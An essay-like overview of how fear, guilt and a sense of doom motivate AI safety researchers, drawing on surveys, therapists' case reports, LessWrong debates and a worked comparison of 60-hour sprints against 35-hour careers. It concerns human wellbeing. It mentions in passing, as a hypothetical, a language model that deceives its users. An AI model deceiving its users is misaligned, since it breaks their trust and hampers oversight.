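# Urgency, guilt and doom as motives in AI safety research, and what they do to judgement

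## Urgency, guilt and doom as reasons to work on AI safety

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this definition simple and appealing, but argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field often talk about their work in ways that do not fit it. Many of those people are most concerned that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone, perhaps within a few years. In the field's slang, *doom* is the expectation that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI with a given level of ability will arrive. Some people who expect doom on short timelines work out of fear, guilt or a sense of emergency, and their colleagues have argued for years about whether this makes their research better or worse.

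### Where the field came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI says its original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had realised that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, which researchers now call alignment. Between 2006 and 2012, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to LessWrong, a community blog where many alignment researchers still publish and argue.

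Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation or a career does the most good. The movement's best-known funder in the field, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, a news site that gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. The article describes researchers, funders and company staff who live near each other, work together and date each other. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, describes a common path into the field, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and picks a career by asking where it will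 do the most good. The researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* all knew effective altruism or the "rationality" community around LessWrong, and most took an active part in at least one.

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 400 in total in 2022. These estimates are based on staff pages, LinkedIn and a final intuitive guess. One reader suspected an undercount of 50 to 100% because each revision had raised the older figures.

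AI safety work has also changed in character. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which uses a table of 323 events, reports that philosophy and strategy fell from 67% of activity in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. The early period contains only nine events, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the 67% figure. Someone who works on AI safety today may be at a company such as Anthropic, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute, and may never have read Yudkowsky, but the argument that drew in the first recruits still circulates.

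### How the argument turns into fear and guilt

The argument is that everyone may die, few people are working to prevent it, and time is short. MIRI's *The Problem* makes about the strongest version of this argument. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. They were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

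A University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, described in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggests that most do not share the worry. Not everyone who takes the risk seriously expects doom, either. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty about the odds and cites two critics, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who put the chance of catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. It responds that if a plane had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing, you would want people working to make it safer.

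So the argument can grip even people who think survival is likely, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,100 workers together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point over ten years. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million lives, or about 73,000 per worker. If each works 20,000 hours in that time, that comes to three or four lives an hour, so spending three hours on a board game instead of working would mean about eleven fewer lives saved.

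People in the field do think this way. In June 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, gave board games and holidays as examples, since every moment spent on them is a moment not spent reducing the risk. This reasoning is flawed because it values every hour at the average. An extra hour of work at eleven at night is worth less when a person is tired, and may do damage the next morning. People can still feel guilty after recognising this, because the stakes always dwarf whatever they have already done. The persistent form of this guilt is called *scrupulosity*, which is excessive worry about whether one is doing enough, or doing wrong.

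Fear motivates people more directly. They and their families are in danger, hardly anyone else seems to be dealing with it, and the work gives little comfort. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 generally did not think the field was on track to solve its central problem. Fear can produce *urgency*, the felt need to act at once. Urgency is different from the belief that little time is left, which a calm person can hold. Prolonged urgency may lead to *burnout*, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work.

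People in a close community can also work hard to win each other's approval. Rodriguez's guest, the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg, observed that people can come to feel they gain status by working the hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it. Rodriguez admitted to having thought the wish to work harder was purely about impact, then finding that it came partly from wanting admiration and a manager's good opinion.

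### Four kinds of motivation

The psychologists Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, sort motives by how far a person has made the reason for acting their own. A researcher who tests language models for deception might stay late on a Friday evening to rerun an experiment that gave an odd result.

A researcher may be working late because her funder wants the result by Monday and might not renew her grant. She would go home if the funder moved the deadline. Her motivation is *external*, meaning that somebody else has attached a reward or a punishment to the work.

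A researcher may also stay at work when nobody is waiting for the result, because she would be ashamed to sit at dinner while the world is in danger. Ryan and Deci call this kind of motivation *introjected*. She has taken on a demand without fully accepting it, and she now enforces it herself, feeling guilty when she fails to meet it and like a good person when she does.

A researcher with *identified* motivation stays because she has thought about it and believes the test matters. She may be tired and not enjoying herself. But if a colleague persuades her that the rerun can wait until Monday, she can leave with an easy mind, whereas the ashamed researcher would still feel guilty after leaving.

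*Intrinsic* motivation is interest in the thing itself. She wants to know why the model did that, and she would want to know even if nothing hung on the answer. (This has its own risk, which is that she chases the odd result while a duller experiment matters more.)

Ryan and Deci also describe an "integrated" kind of motivation, in which a value the person endorses fits with their other values and feelings. Some researchers leave it out and use only four kinds, as in *The school-subject-specificity hypothesis*, a study of pupils.

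External and introjected motives together make up *controlled motivation*, which means acting under pressure, including pressure one puts on oneself. Identified and intrinsic motives make up *autonomous motivation*, which means acting from interest or from values one endorses. Guilt comes from inside, but it counts as controlled motivation, as does responding to a funder's threats. *Relationships Between Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Regulations, and Behavioral Engagement in Mathematics* explains that the person's self-worth depends on other people's approval, which they never fully control.

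*Obligation-based motivation* means working because one feels one must, and would feel guilt or shame otherwise. It is a form of introjected motivation, whereas working from endorsed care for the people at risk is identified motivation. The word "duty" covers both, which causes much confusion. If someone says "I have a duty to do this" and means that she has considered the matter and agrees, she is not working from guilt.

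Fear is harder to classify. Ryan and Deci count fear of punishment as controlled motivation, but extinction is not a punishment for working too little. A researcher who is afraid for her children may endorse every hour she works to protect them, or she may work out of dread and wish she could stop. Ryan and Deci also stress that most people act from several motives at once. The Friday-evening researcher could easily be curious, ashamed and late with her grant report.

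### An urgent situation and an urgent motive

People discussing AI safety often conflate the claim that the situation is urgent with the claim that feeling urgency makes for good work. The first claim is about AI, the second is about people, and either can be true without the other.

Greenberg compares someone working on an urgent problem to an athlete who cares only about winning at the Olympics. That athlete still takes rest days, because training at the limit every day leads to injury. Rodriguez (2026), introducing the conversation, calls fear an alarm for short bursts of drastic action and says people cannot live in fear productively for months or years. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) summarises an essay in which Anna Salamon, a long-standing LessWrong writer, makes a similar point about AI. Salamon accepts that AI is an emergency in an important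 sense, but denies that most people would help more by burning themselves out now than by working at a pace they can keep up.

A sense of urgency can improve research even when the work is not urgent. A conference deadline can make researchers drop a dead end and finish a paper, even though a week's delay would make no difference to the world. Similarly, a researcher who expects superhuman AI in three years, when it is forty years away, might do her best work because of that mistake.

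Even a good argument for a 90% chance of extinction therefore doesn't show that guilt is a good way to motivate work. A friend's breakdown is also not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

The claims are connected, because the harm done by wearing people out depends on how long the field will need them. By that measure, a researcher whose health gives out after two years has lost little if powerful AI is eighteen months away, but most of her useful career if it is fifteen years away. This is why people talk about *crunch time*, the period just before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, when they think safety work matters most. Someone who believes crunch time has begun can accept everything Greenberg said about athletes and answer that the race is today. Even then, the answer only works if urgency improves research over those eighteen months.

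### What judgement covers

Much of the argument is about judgement, because extra hours are little use if they go to the wrong thing. Judgement here includes choosing a problem, estimating timelines, ranking priorities, and noticing that one's own work is failing. MIRI has done all four. From 2013 it chose to work on foundational mathematics. In 2017 its leaders came to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they tried more engineering-heavy research alongside the mathematics. By 2020 they doubted that their own research directions, or the field's, would bear fruit in time. In 2023 they moved much of their effort to public communication.

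Fear and guilt could distort any of these decisions through *motivated reasoning*, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants or needs it to be true. A researcher who has given five years to a method out of obligation has a strong reason not to see that it is failing. The bias can also favour alarm. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warn that worried colleagues may over-interpret experiments as signs of "rogue" AI. MIRI's case suggests that alarm doesn't always stop people from recognising failure, since few organisations were more alarmed and its leaders still wrote off their own programme. But people who expect everything to fail may find it easier than most to conclude that their own work has failed.

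People disagree about three questions of fact: whether pressure narrows *exploration* (the effort researchers spend on questions and methods whose value nobody yet knows), whether it biases researchers' beliefs about timelines and priorities, and whether obligation sustains effort better than curiosity does.

The writers most associated with the four main positions all take the danger from AI seriously. Yudkowsky argues for "heroic responsibility", the view that anyone who sees the problem is responsible for the outcome, whatever their job. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, wants people to work just as seriously, but out of care for what could be lost rather than guilt. Valentine, who uses only that name on LessWrong, holds that much of the talk about AI risk there is a way of covering emotional pain with intense thought, and that people in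 that state do not see the situation accurately. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Salamon want researchers to protect their curiosity and their *general capacities*, the skills, knowledge, health and relationships that stay useful whichever plan turns out to be right.

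## What people in AI safety report about guilt, fear and burnout

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, posted an anonymous survey on the effective altruism movement's online forum about the psychological difficulties of working on problems such as existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), AI safety and animal welfare. It was open to anyone who did such work or had done it in the past. Rodriguez puts the number of respondents at about 80, though it ranged from 60 to 110 depending on the question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

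Respondents picked their difficulties from a list, and the median respondent picked six. Greenberg gave these shares on the 80,000 Hours podcast:

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
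| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said their problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. It seems that respondents can generally do their jobs, but can't stop thinking about them in the evening and feel bad about having gone home. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", because the need in the world has no limit.

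Guilt was more than twice as common as fear of death. This is a little surprising because the group includes people who expect a catastrophe, but some respondents work on farmed animals and have no special reason to fear for their lives. Greenberg did not give separate figures for AI safety.

The percentages are probably too high for these fields as a whole, because people who are untroubled by their work have little reason to spend ten minutes on a form about psychological challenges. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about eleven percentage points, and the difference between 59% and 54% is about four people, so the order of burnout, guilt and anxiety in the table means nothing. The form was also better at recording harm than benefit. A couple of respondents complained that they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health, and others wrote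 that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem. There was no comparison group, such as young lawyers.

Still, roughly 45 people across these causes feel work-related guilt, which is too many to attribute to the temperament of a few bloggers. But we can't estimate from this number how many people in AI safety feel the same.

Two other surveys don't fill the gap because they cover effective altruism as a whole rather than AI safety. One from 2021 drew 352 responses and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems, but its organisers wanted to learn about people who were struggling, not to measure how many there were. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) is open to any adult who engages with effective altruism, whether thriving or not, so its respondents should be less skewed towards people who are struggling.

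### Cocoa, children and hobbies

Individual accounts give a better idea of what the guilt is like. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Anna Salamon mentions people who agonise over whether to buy a hot cocoa. The price hardly matters, but someone who has started to judge every choice by its effect on human extinction has no good way to decide about a drink and can't easily go back to just wanting one.

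Salamon described a more serious case, her own, in the comments on *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Around 2016 she badly wanted to try to have a child. But she thought that powerful AI might come soon and that she could help make it safe, so she probably ought to wait. She questioned her gut feelings with every technique she knew, and consulted everyone nearby who seemed likely to understand the psychology. Her gut feelings seemed to favour waiting, in the hope of having a child after superhuman AI had arrived. Most of the people she asked thought her reasoning was sound, both then and when she asked again a few years later. Yet she had slid into "a sort of bleached out depression", in which she found it hard to care about anything and easier to go through the motions of trying.

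Salamon traced the depression to the decision in hindsight, and one person's hindsight is weak evidence about causes. What is more worrying is that her precautions failed. If she is right about what happened, a colleague who says that giving up children has cost nothing may be sincere and mistaken. (If she is wrong, the same reasoning would let anybody find hidden damage in a contented person.)

She had also misjudged how long she would need to keep going. In 2009 she told herself she only had to work hard for about five years, or maybe ten, because by then so many others would have joined that her contribution would be negligible, so cutting corners seemed all right. Thirteen years later she still thought her contribution mattered.

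In her essay, she reports that many people lose the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests when they take up effective altruism or AI safety, even when they can find the time. People tell her that they set aside a Saturday to sit on a beach with friends and some beer, then find they can no longer enjoy it. She had the same problem for many years.

When a reader, Howie Lempel, asked how many people she had in mind, Salamon could think of five who had brought it up unprompted and whose names and details she remembered. She inferred the same about roughly twenty more. Some of those had talked about trouble with hobbies and about feeling haunted by "wasting" time, without connecting the two. Others had agreed when she described the pattern, and she admitted she might have put the idea in their heads. She did not say how many people she had talked to, so the count can't be turned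 into a rate. Another reader, Laura B, wondered whether these people were prone to depression and would have neglected themselves in any job. Salamon agreed that somebody should try to work out the causes in detail.

James Lucassen, commenting on the same essay, wrote that overwork can be hard to resist for someone who takes pride in self-discipline, because it feels virtuous straight away and the harm comes later. Lucassen had often stayed up to get more done that day, even when it was obviously going to spoil the next one. Rodriguez, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, traced part of her guilt to a belief that she might be one of the few people who could make the difference, which she called a bit of a saviour complex. When she thinks about it calmly, she doesn't believe that a few more hours of her work each week will decide whether things go well.

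Logan Strohl, who also writes on LessWrong, has a model of burnout that would explain much of this. Strohl thinks people in effective altruism usually burn out because they spend a long time serving the values they think they should have and neglecting the ones they actually have. For example, someone may care about music, a family and being good at chess, but decide that only the number of lives saved should count. Ryan and Deci would call the resulting motive introjected, because the person enforces on themselves a demand they have never fully accepted. Greenberg made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the longer people ignore their values, the stronger the pull of those values and the greater the psychological strain, and that this is one cause of burnout.

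Strohl's model implies that someone who works 35 hours a week and has given up everything else she wanted may burn out sooner than someone who works 60 hours and hasn't. This could be tested, but not with Greenberg's figures, which he did not break down by hours worked. Without such a test, the model is too easy to apply after the fact, because almost everyone who burns out has been neglecting something.

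### What therapists see

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said the trouble often begins with excitement, as people have learned something important that hardly anyone else takes seriously and have a chance to help. Rodriguez felt this herself, and compared the ideas to good science fiction. Then people may enter a low-level state of emergency, in which they check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. After more years in the work, some patients alternate between intense work and collapse, and some come to feel that nothing they do matters.

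The early high helps explain why people stay in a state that hurts them. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, commented on Salamon's essay that emergencies attract him because every move is forced. If there is a fire, he puts it out, and doesn't have to feel awkward or uncertain about anything else. He had begun to notice that he was drawn to such situations even when they weren't worth it.

In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov describes six clients or composites from his work with people in the field. He changed the details so that nobody could recognise them. "Alex", an engineer at a company that works on ageing, quits because he thinks AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing by itself, and he wonders whether there is any point in flossing his teeth. "Bella" is afraid because nobody can tell her whether she has one year left or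 five, and her therapist makes the fear worse by treating it as irrational. "Chang" studies the inner workings of AI models and has a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He lives far from others in the field, and at his aunt's birthday party his relatives were politely curious about alignment but then lost interest.

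"Dmitry", an undergraduate, is the closest to the usual picture of burnout. He is always thinking about AI safety or working on it, and he neglects the rest of his life. When he can't go on, he doesn't understand what has happened, and he then becomes depressed because he can't work on AI safety. "Ezra", a recent graduate, finds everyone in the field intimidatingly clever. He applies to several organisations, gets no offers, and takes an ordinary job to pay his bills. "Francesca", a computer scientist, finds the arguments for the danger convincing but loses confidence in them because so many eminent colleagues aren't worried.

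Only Dmitry's trouble comes mainly from overwork. Chang is lonely, Ezra can't find a job, and Francesca doesn't know whom to believe. Ivanov says that these problems also occur outside AI safety, but are far more common among his clients who work on it than among his other clients. But a therapist only meets people who come for help, and one known for writing about AI safety will attract people troubled by it. Ivanov's cases are therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it happens.

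*Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026) is a more recent account by someone who has not yet got into the field and writes from a region with little access to AI safety networks. The author had tended towards depressive feelings for many years, so AI can hardly be the whole cause, and kept mistaking the warning signs for failures of discipline or productivity. Writing about it took another six months, partly because timelines seemed too short for the post to be worth the effort.

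### Staff at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute

Most of these writers feel guilty about doing too little. People who build or test the most advanced models can instead worry that they are doing harm.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, were on sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of that report, attributes the low morale to a tight schedule for testing models before release and to worry about how fast the technology is advancing and spreading. A former employee told the newspaper that believing you work on the most important problem in the world can lead to a very stressful and at times toxic culture and management style.

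SBS's *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a Korean account of the same report, cites a Google DeepMind employee who said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission. The employee said that many colleagues were confused and were resigning or taking sick leave, and that some felt they were losing control and some felt they were building something truly harmful. The employee also mentioned an April protest by Google staff over the Pentagon's use of the company's models for classified military work, a concern unrelated to extinction. Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI in 2026 and went home to Vietnam, described the damage AI work does to mental health as real, miserable and frightening.

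Earlier in September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher formerly of OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he also said that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. Coxon had just resigned publicly over the danger, so he is not a neutral witness to his former colleagues' mood. The Financial Times relied largely on unnamed sources. Nobody outside these organisations knows what share of their staff feel this way, or whether they take more sick leave than staff at a high-pressure software company.

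### Whether the work suffers

Of Greenberg's respondents, 52% said that their problems hurt their effectiveness. This is weak evidence that distress makes research worse, because they were judging themselves, and 60% of the same group reported imposter syndrome, so many of them probably underrate their work habitually. People can also overestimate how well they are doing. Salamon went through the motions for a long time before she understood that something was wrong, and the people she consulted didn't see it either.

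To find out whether guilt makes research worse, someone would have to judge the research, ideally without knowing which researchers felt guilty. Nobody has done this for the people in these accounts. It would also help to know what they would have done if they had been calm. The belief that brings people into the field also distresses them, so without the guilt, a given researcher might write better papers or might never have entered the field.

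The absences at the AI Security Institute are a more direct loss because they take away testers' hours and experience. Kommersant points out that losing experienced people reduces independent testing at a time when nobody can rule out dangerous flaws in new models. The sick leave doesn't show whether the testers who stay judge models less well under strain.

### Three explanations

Most people who write about this distress blame the stakes. They think the possibility that everyone will die is hard to live with, and harder still for someone who believes their own effort might affect it. The respondent for whom no amount of work was enough fits this explanation well.

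Other people in the movement suspect that the cause is more ordinary. AI safety is full of ambitious young people on short contracts who compete for status and a small number of good jobs. So is academic research, where few people can be worrying about the end of the world. In 2020 the journal Nature surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, and 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. That is close to Greenberg's 45%, although his question also covered people who had only thought of cutting back. In Nature's 2019 survey of about 6,300 doctoral students, 49% said their university had a culture of long hours, sometimes including work through the night.

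Anxiety and depression are harder to compare. A meta-analysis of studies of doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of anxiety in 17% and of depression in 24%. Those figures aren't comparable with the 54% of Greenberg's respondents who ticked "anxiety or worry", because people can tick a word on a list without having symptoms that reach a clinical threshold. Greenberg said only that very few respondents seemed to have a disorder. If "very few" means fewer than one in six, his respondents may be better off than doctoral students.

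Defenders of the first explanation reply that academia is notorious for bad pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in a well-funded field are as unhappy as postdocs, something else must be the cause, and the stakes are the obvious candidate.

But a well-funded field can still be an insecure place to work. People who run AI safety training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, while the estimate for the whole field in 2025 was about 1,100 full-time equivalents. (The two numbers measure different things, because many fellowships last only a few months and several can follow one another in a year.) Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. MATS, a leading training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and between 4% and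 7% more recently. In one cohort of 18 that MATS followed for five months after an extension of the programme, three people had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. Someone who has to apply for a new position every few months, which is roughly the position of Ivanov's Ezra, might well have trouble switching off, and might feel like an imposter, without thinking much about extinction.

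Attributing exhaustion to the stakes is also the more flattering explanation, since it makes exhaustion a sign of how important the work is. It may still be true, but the flattery is a reason to ask for better evidence before accepting it.

Belief in high stakes can also make working conditions worse. When Salamon wrote that she saw too much burnout, Ben Pace replied that the cases he could think of came from poor conditions, with heavy expectations and little power, management or resources, or from an empty promise of community. Salamon liked the observation and added that she had heard people justify leaving such conditions in place by saying that AI risk is an emergency and managers have no time to fix them. The former AI Security Institute employee made much the same complaint. If they are right, a manager's belief in the stakes can wear out even a researcher who isn't distressed about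 extinction, because it affects how the manager runs the team.

A third explanation is lack of hope. On this view, burnout in AI safety comes from working on something you don't expect to succeed, when you also expect to die if it fails, and seldom from overwork. The main evidence is that some people take weeks or months off and still have exactly the same problem when they return, which you wouldn't expect if they had only been tired. The DeepMind employee's "impossible mission" sounds like an example of this.

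Hopelessness probably can't explain all the burnout Greenberg found. In his survey, 29% of respondents reported depression or hopelessness, and 59% reported burnout. Even if every hopeless respondent was also burned out, about half of the burned-out respondents had not reported hopelessness. The failed holidays don't settle whether hopelessness is the cause either, because a researcher who returns from two months off also returns to the same manager, expiring grant and neglected wish for a family. Depression can also make people hopeless. A rough test is whether someone feels hopeless about most things or only about AI. Hopelessness about most things is more likely to be a symptom than the cause.

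## The case for urgency and obligation

Someone can accept all these accounts of guilt and burnout and still think the pressure is worth it. If AI may kill everyone within a few years, even slightly better odds of survival would justify exhausting a few hundred researchers, just as a forest fire justifies asking a crew to work through the evening. On this view, a researcher who feels calm may not have taken the danger in.

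A fire crew knows that more hours of work put out more of the fire, but people who favour urgency and obligation in AI safety still have to show that pressure produces more useful research. They offer several arguments that it does.

### Heroic responsibility

One of the best-known arguments comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote to illustrate his ideas about reasoning. Hermione thinks the responsible way to deal with bullies is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her handle it. Harry replies that if the bullying goes on, it is still Hermione's fault, even if she followed the rules, somebody else was in charge and she tried her best. He calls this attitude *heroic responsibility*. LessWrong's reference entry on the term defines it as responsibility for getting the job done no matter what, without shifting any of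 it on to others.

Suppose a researcher finds that a new language model deceives its users. She sends a careful report to the company, which releases the model unchanged. By ordinary standards she has done her job. Heroic responsibility would require her to find out why the report changed nothing and try something else, such as demonstrating the deception to the company's executives.

This attitude is more useful in AI safety than in most work. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge can report it and leave the rest to an inspector, who has the power to close the bridge. Nobody has that power over AI development as a whole. The field also has only about 1,100 people, and many important tasks are in no one's job description, so they don't get done if everyone does only their own part.

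Whether the attitude requires guilt is less clear. According to HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes*, Yudkowsky endorsed the replies to a Reddit thread about the chapter. In one of them, a commenter argued that it doesn't really matter whose fault something is, and that responsibility means what you are willing to do about it. On that view, a person could take heroic responsibility because they care about the people at risk and endorse that motive, which Ryan and Deci would count as identified motivation. But Harry does talk about fault, and a scrupulous reader will notice that.

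The campaigner Holly Elmore, in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, describes being angry with herself for failing to make more people see that they shouldn't build superintelligence. The anger felt like compassion and duty, but she calls it "a delusion of omnipotence" because she was assuming that she could save the world if she tried harder. Each day that she didn't succeed seemed to be her own failure.

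A defender of heroic responsibility can answer that if you are committed to getting the job done no matter what, and blaming yourself makes you worse at it, you should stop blaming yourself, and should also sleep and delegate. This is a good answer, but a defender who gives it is defending only concern for the result and has given up guilt as a motive.

*Astronomical waste and conscientious objection* makes a case for obligation itself, as something people owe each other. Its author feels a duty towards those who take less comfortable roles that matter just as much, and compares this to conscientious objectors in wartime, who often worked so hard that nobody could say they had the easier jobs. The author sets burnout aside in a footnote. Such solidarity may well hold a group together. But a researcher who makes herself as tired as a colleague in a harsher job does not make his job easier,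 so the duty can require suffering that helps nobody.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post, usually known as "Death with Dignity", ended with an exchange about whether it was an April Fools' joke. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that exchange were jokes, and that MIRI had not given up.

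Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Going from a 50% chance to 67% earns one bit, as does going from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, although the first improvement saves far more lives in expectation. Somebody who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still earn dignity by improving the odds.

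*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why anyone would want such a strange goal. People who care about an outcome but think they have no decent chance of achieving it often do nothing about it. They lie in bed depressed, or take a well-paid technology job and spend the money on short-term pleasures. This tendency is very hard to change, and persuading yourself that things are going well would be dishonest, so Yudkowsky changed the goal to one people can reach.

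He also thought this would protect their judgement. Someone who needs hope in order to work will be tempted to assume that a favourite plan is feasible because otherwise everyone dies. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If they make three, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. A person who doesn't need the plan to work can admit that it is failing and look for a better one.

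Yudkowsky did not ask for overwork in the post. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about as likely as not, had burned himself out to some degree, and didn't regret it. Now that the odds seemed much worse, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

His reasoning implies that someone who is almost certain of doom has less reason to work herself to exhaustion than someone who thinks it could go either way. If *p* is the chance of survival, a small improvement in the log odds raises that chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the chance of survival is 1%. If a year's work improves the log odds by the same small amount in both cases, it raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at even odds.

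The post affected readers differently. One said it had brought them to tears. Another found it extremely depressing and wondered whether to live purely for pleasure. A final-year computer science student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two out of three friends not to work on alignment. But another reader said that the post, together with a technical report whose strategy they thought unworkable, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. They had realised that nobody knew what to do and that they couldn't just leave it to the experts. They planned to start with four days of thinking and expected the work to remain a hobby. Someone else replied that the post had moved them in the same way.

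So at least two people said they would start and two said they wouldn't. These were stated intentions from people who felt strongly enough to comment, so we can't tell from them whether the post helped on balance. But they show that the same message of doom can motivate one person and put off another.

One of the objections, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objects only that the "dignity" framing is depressing and probably won't help them do so. In card games, an "out" is a card that would win you the game if you drew it, and a losing player does best to play as though it might come. The dispute is about which framing gets people to work, and the answer probably differs from person to person.

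### Sixty hours a week

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, made a more calculating case for overwork in a comment on Salamon's 2022 essay about emergencies. Salamon had written that she saw more burnout than seemed optimal for reducing AI risk. Shlegeris asked how much burnout would be optimal and suggested it might be a lot, though he stressed that he was very unconfident.

Shlegeris thought that a reasonable number of people are good enough for an alignment organisation to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Trying the 60 hours, and leaving alignment for good if they burn out, might have the highest expected value for such people, especially if work done now is worth much more than work done later. Shlegeris expected early work to be worth more because many more people would want to work on alignment in future.

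An example shows when this is right. Suppose two people each work 48 weeks a year. One works 60 hours a week, burns out after 18 months and never returns, having worked 4,320 hours. The other works 35 hours a week, or 1,680 hours a year, and passes that total after about 2.6 years.

To beat a 35-hour career with no end date, the sprint needs the value of an hour to fall quickly. If it falls at a continuous rate *r*, the sprint is worth 2,880(1 − e^(−1.5*r*))/*r* and the steady career is worth 1,680/*r*. The sprint wins when *r* is above about 0.58, which means that an hour loses more than about 44% of its value each year. The requirement is lower if there is a date after which the work no longer matters:

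| Time until the work stops mattering | Hours from the sprint | Hours at 35 a week | Yearly fall in value needed for the sprint to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4,320 | 2,520 | None |
| 3 years | 4,320 | 5,040 | 20% |
| 5 years | 4,320 | 8,400 | 40% |
| Never | 4,320 | No limit | 44% |

The field's growth gives a rough idea of how fast the value of an hour's work falls. The estimates of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year. If the value of an hour is inversely proportional to the field's size, it falls by about 29% a year. At that rate, the sprint is better only if the work stops mattering within about 3.4 years.

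In the example, the sixtieth hour of the week is worth as much as the first, which favours the sprint. If every hour after the thirty-fifth is worth half as much, the steady worker catches up after about two years. But the example is also unfair to Shlegeris, who didn't assume that everyone who tries 60 hours will burn out. Someone who can keep that up for ten years does far more than someone who works 35 hours. If every hour is worth the same and the alternative is a ten-year career at 35 hours, trying 60 gets more done on average when the chance of lasting ten years is above about 51%.

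Shlegeris's hiring bar could settle the question without this arithmetic. If working 35 hours a week falls below the bar and so counts for nothing, working any number of hours above the bar is better. Much of Salamon's reply was about why those 35 hours would still count.

### Salamon's reply

Salamon thanked Shlegeris for saying something unpopular, but disagreed with nearly every premise. She didn't believe that superhuman AI would arrive within two years. She thought the field was growing, but not at a crazy rate, and that a new recruit who kept learning could expect to be better at the job in two years, which might cancel out the fall in the value of labour. Each organisation would also want veterans who already knew how the organisation worked. If the improvement exactly cancels the fall, the sprint is again behind after 2.6 years.

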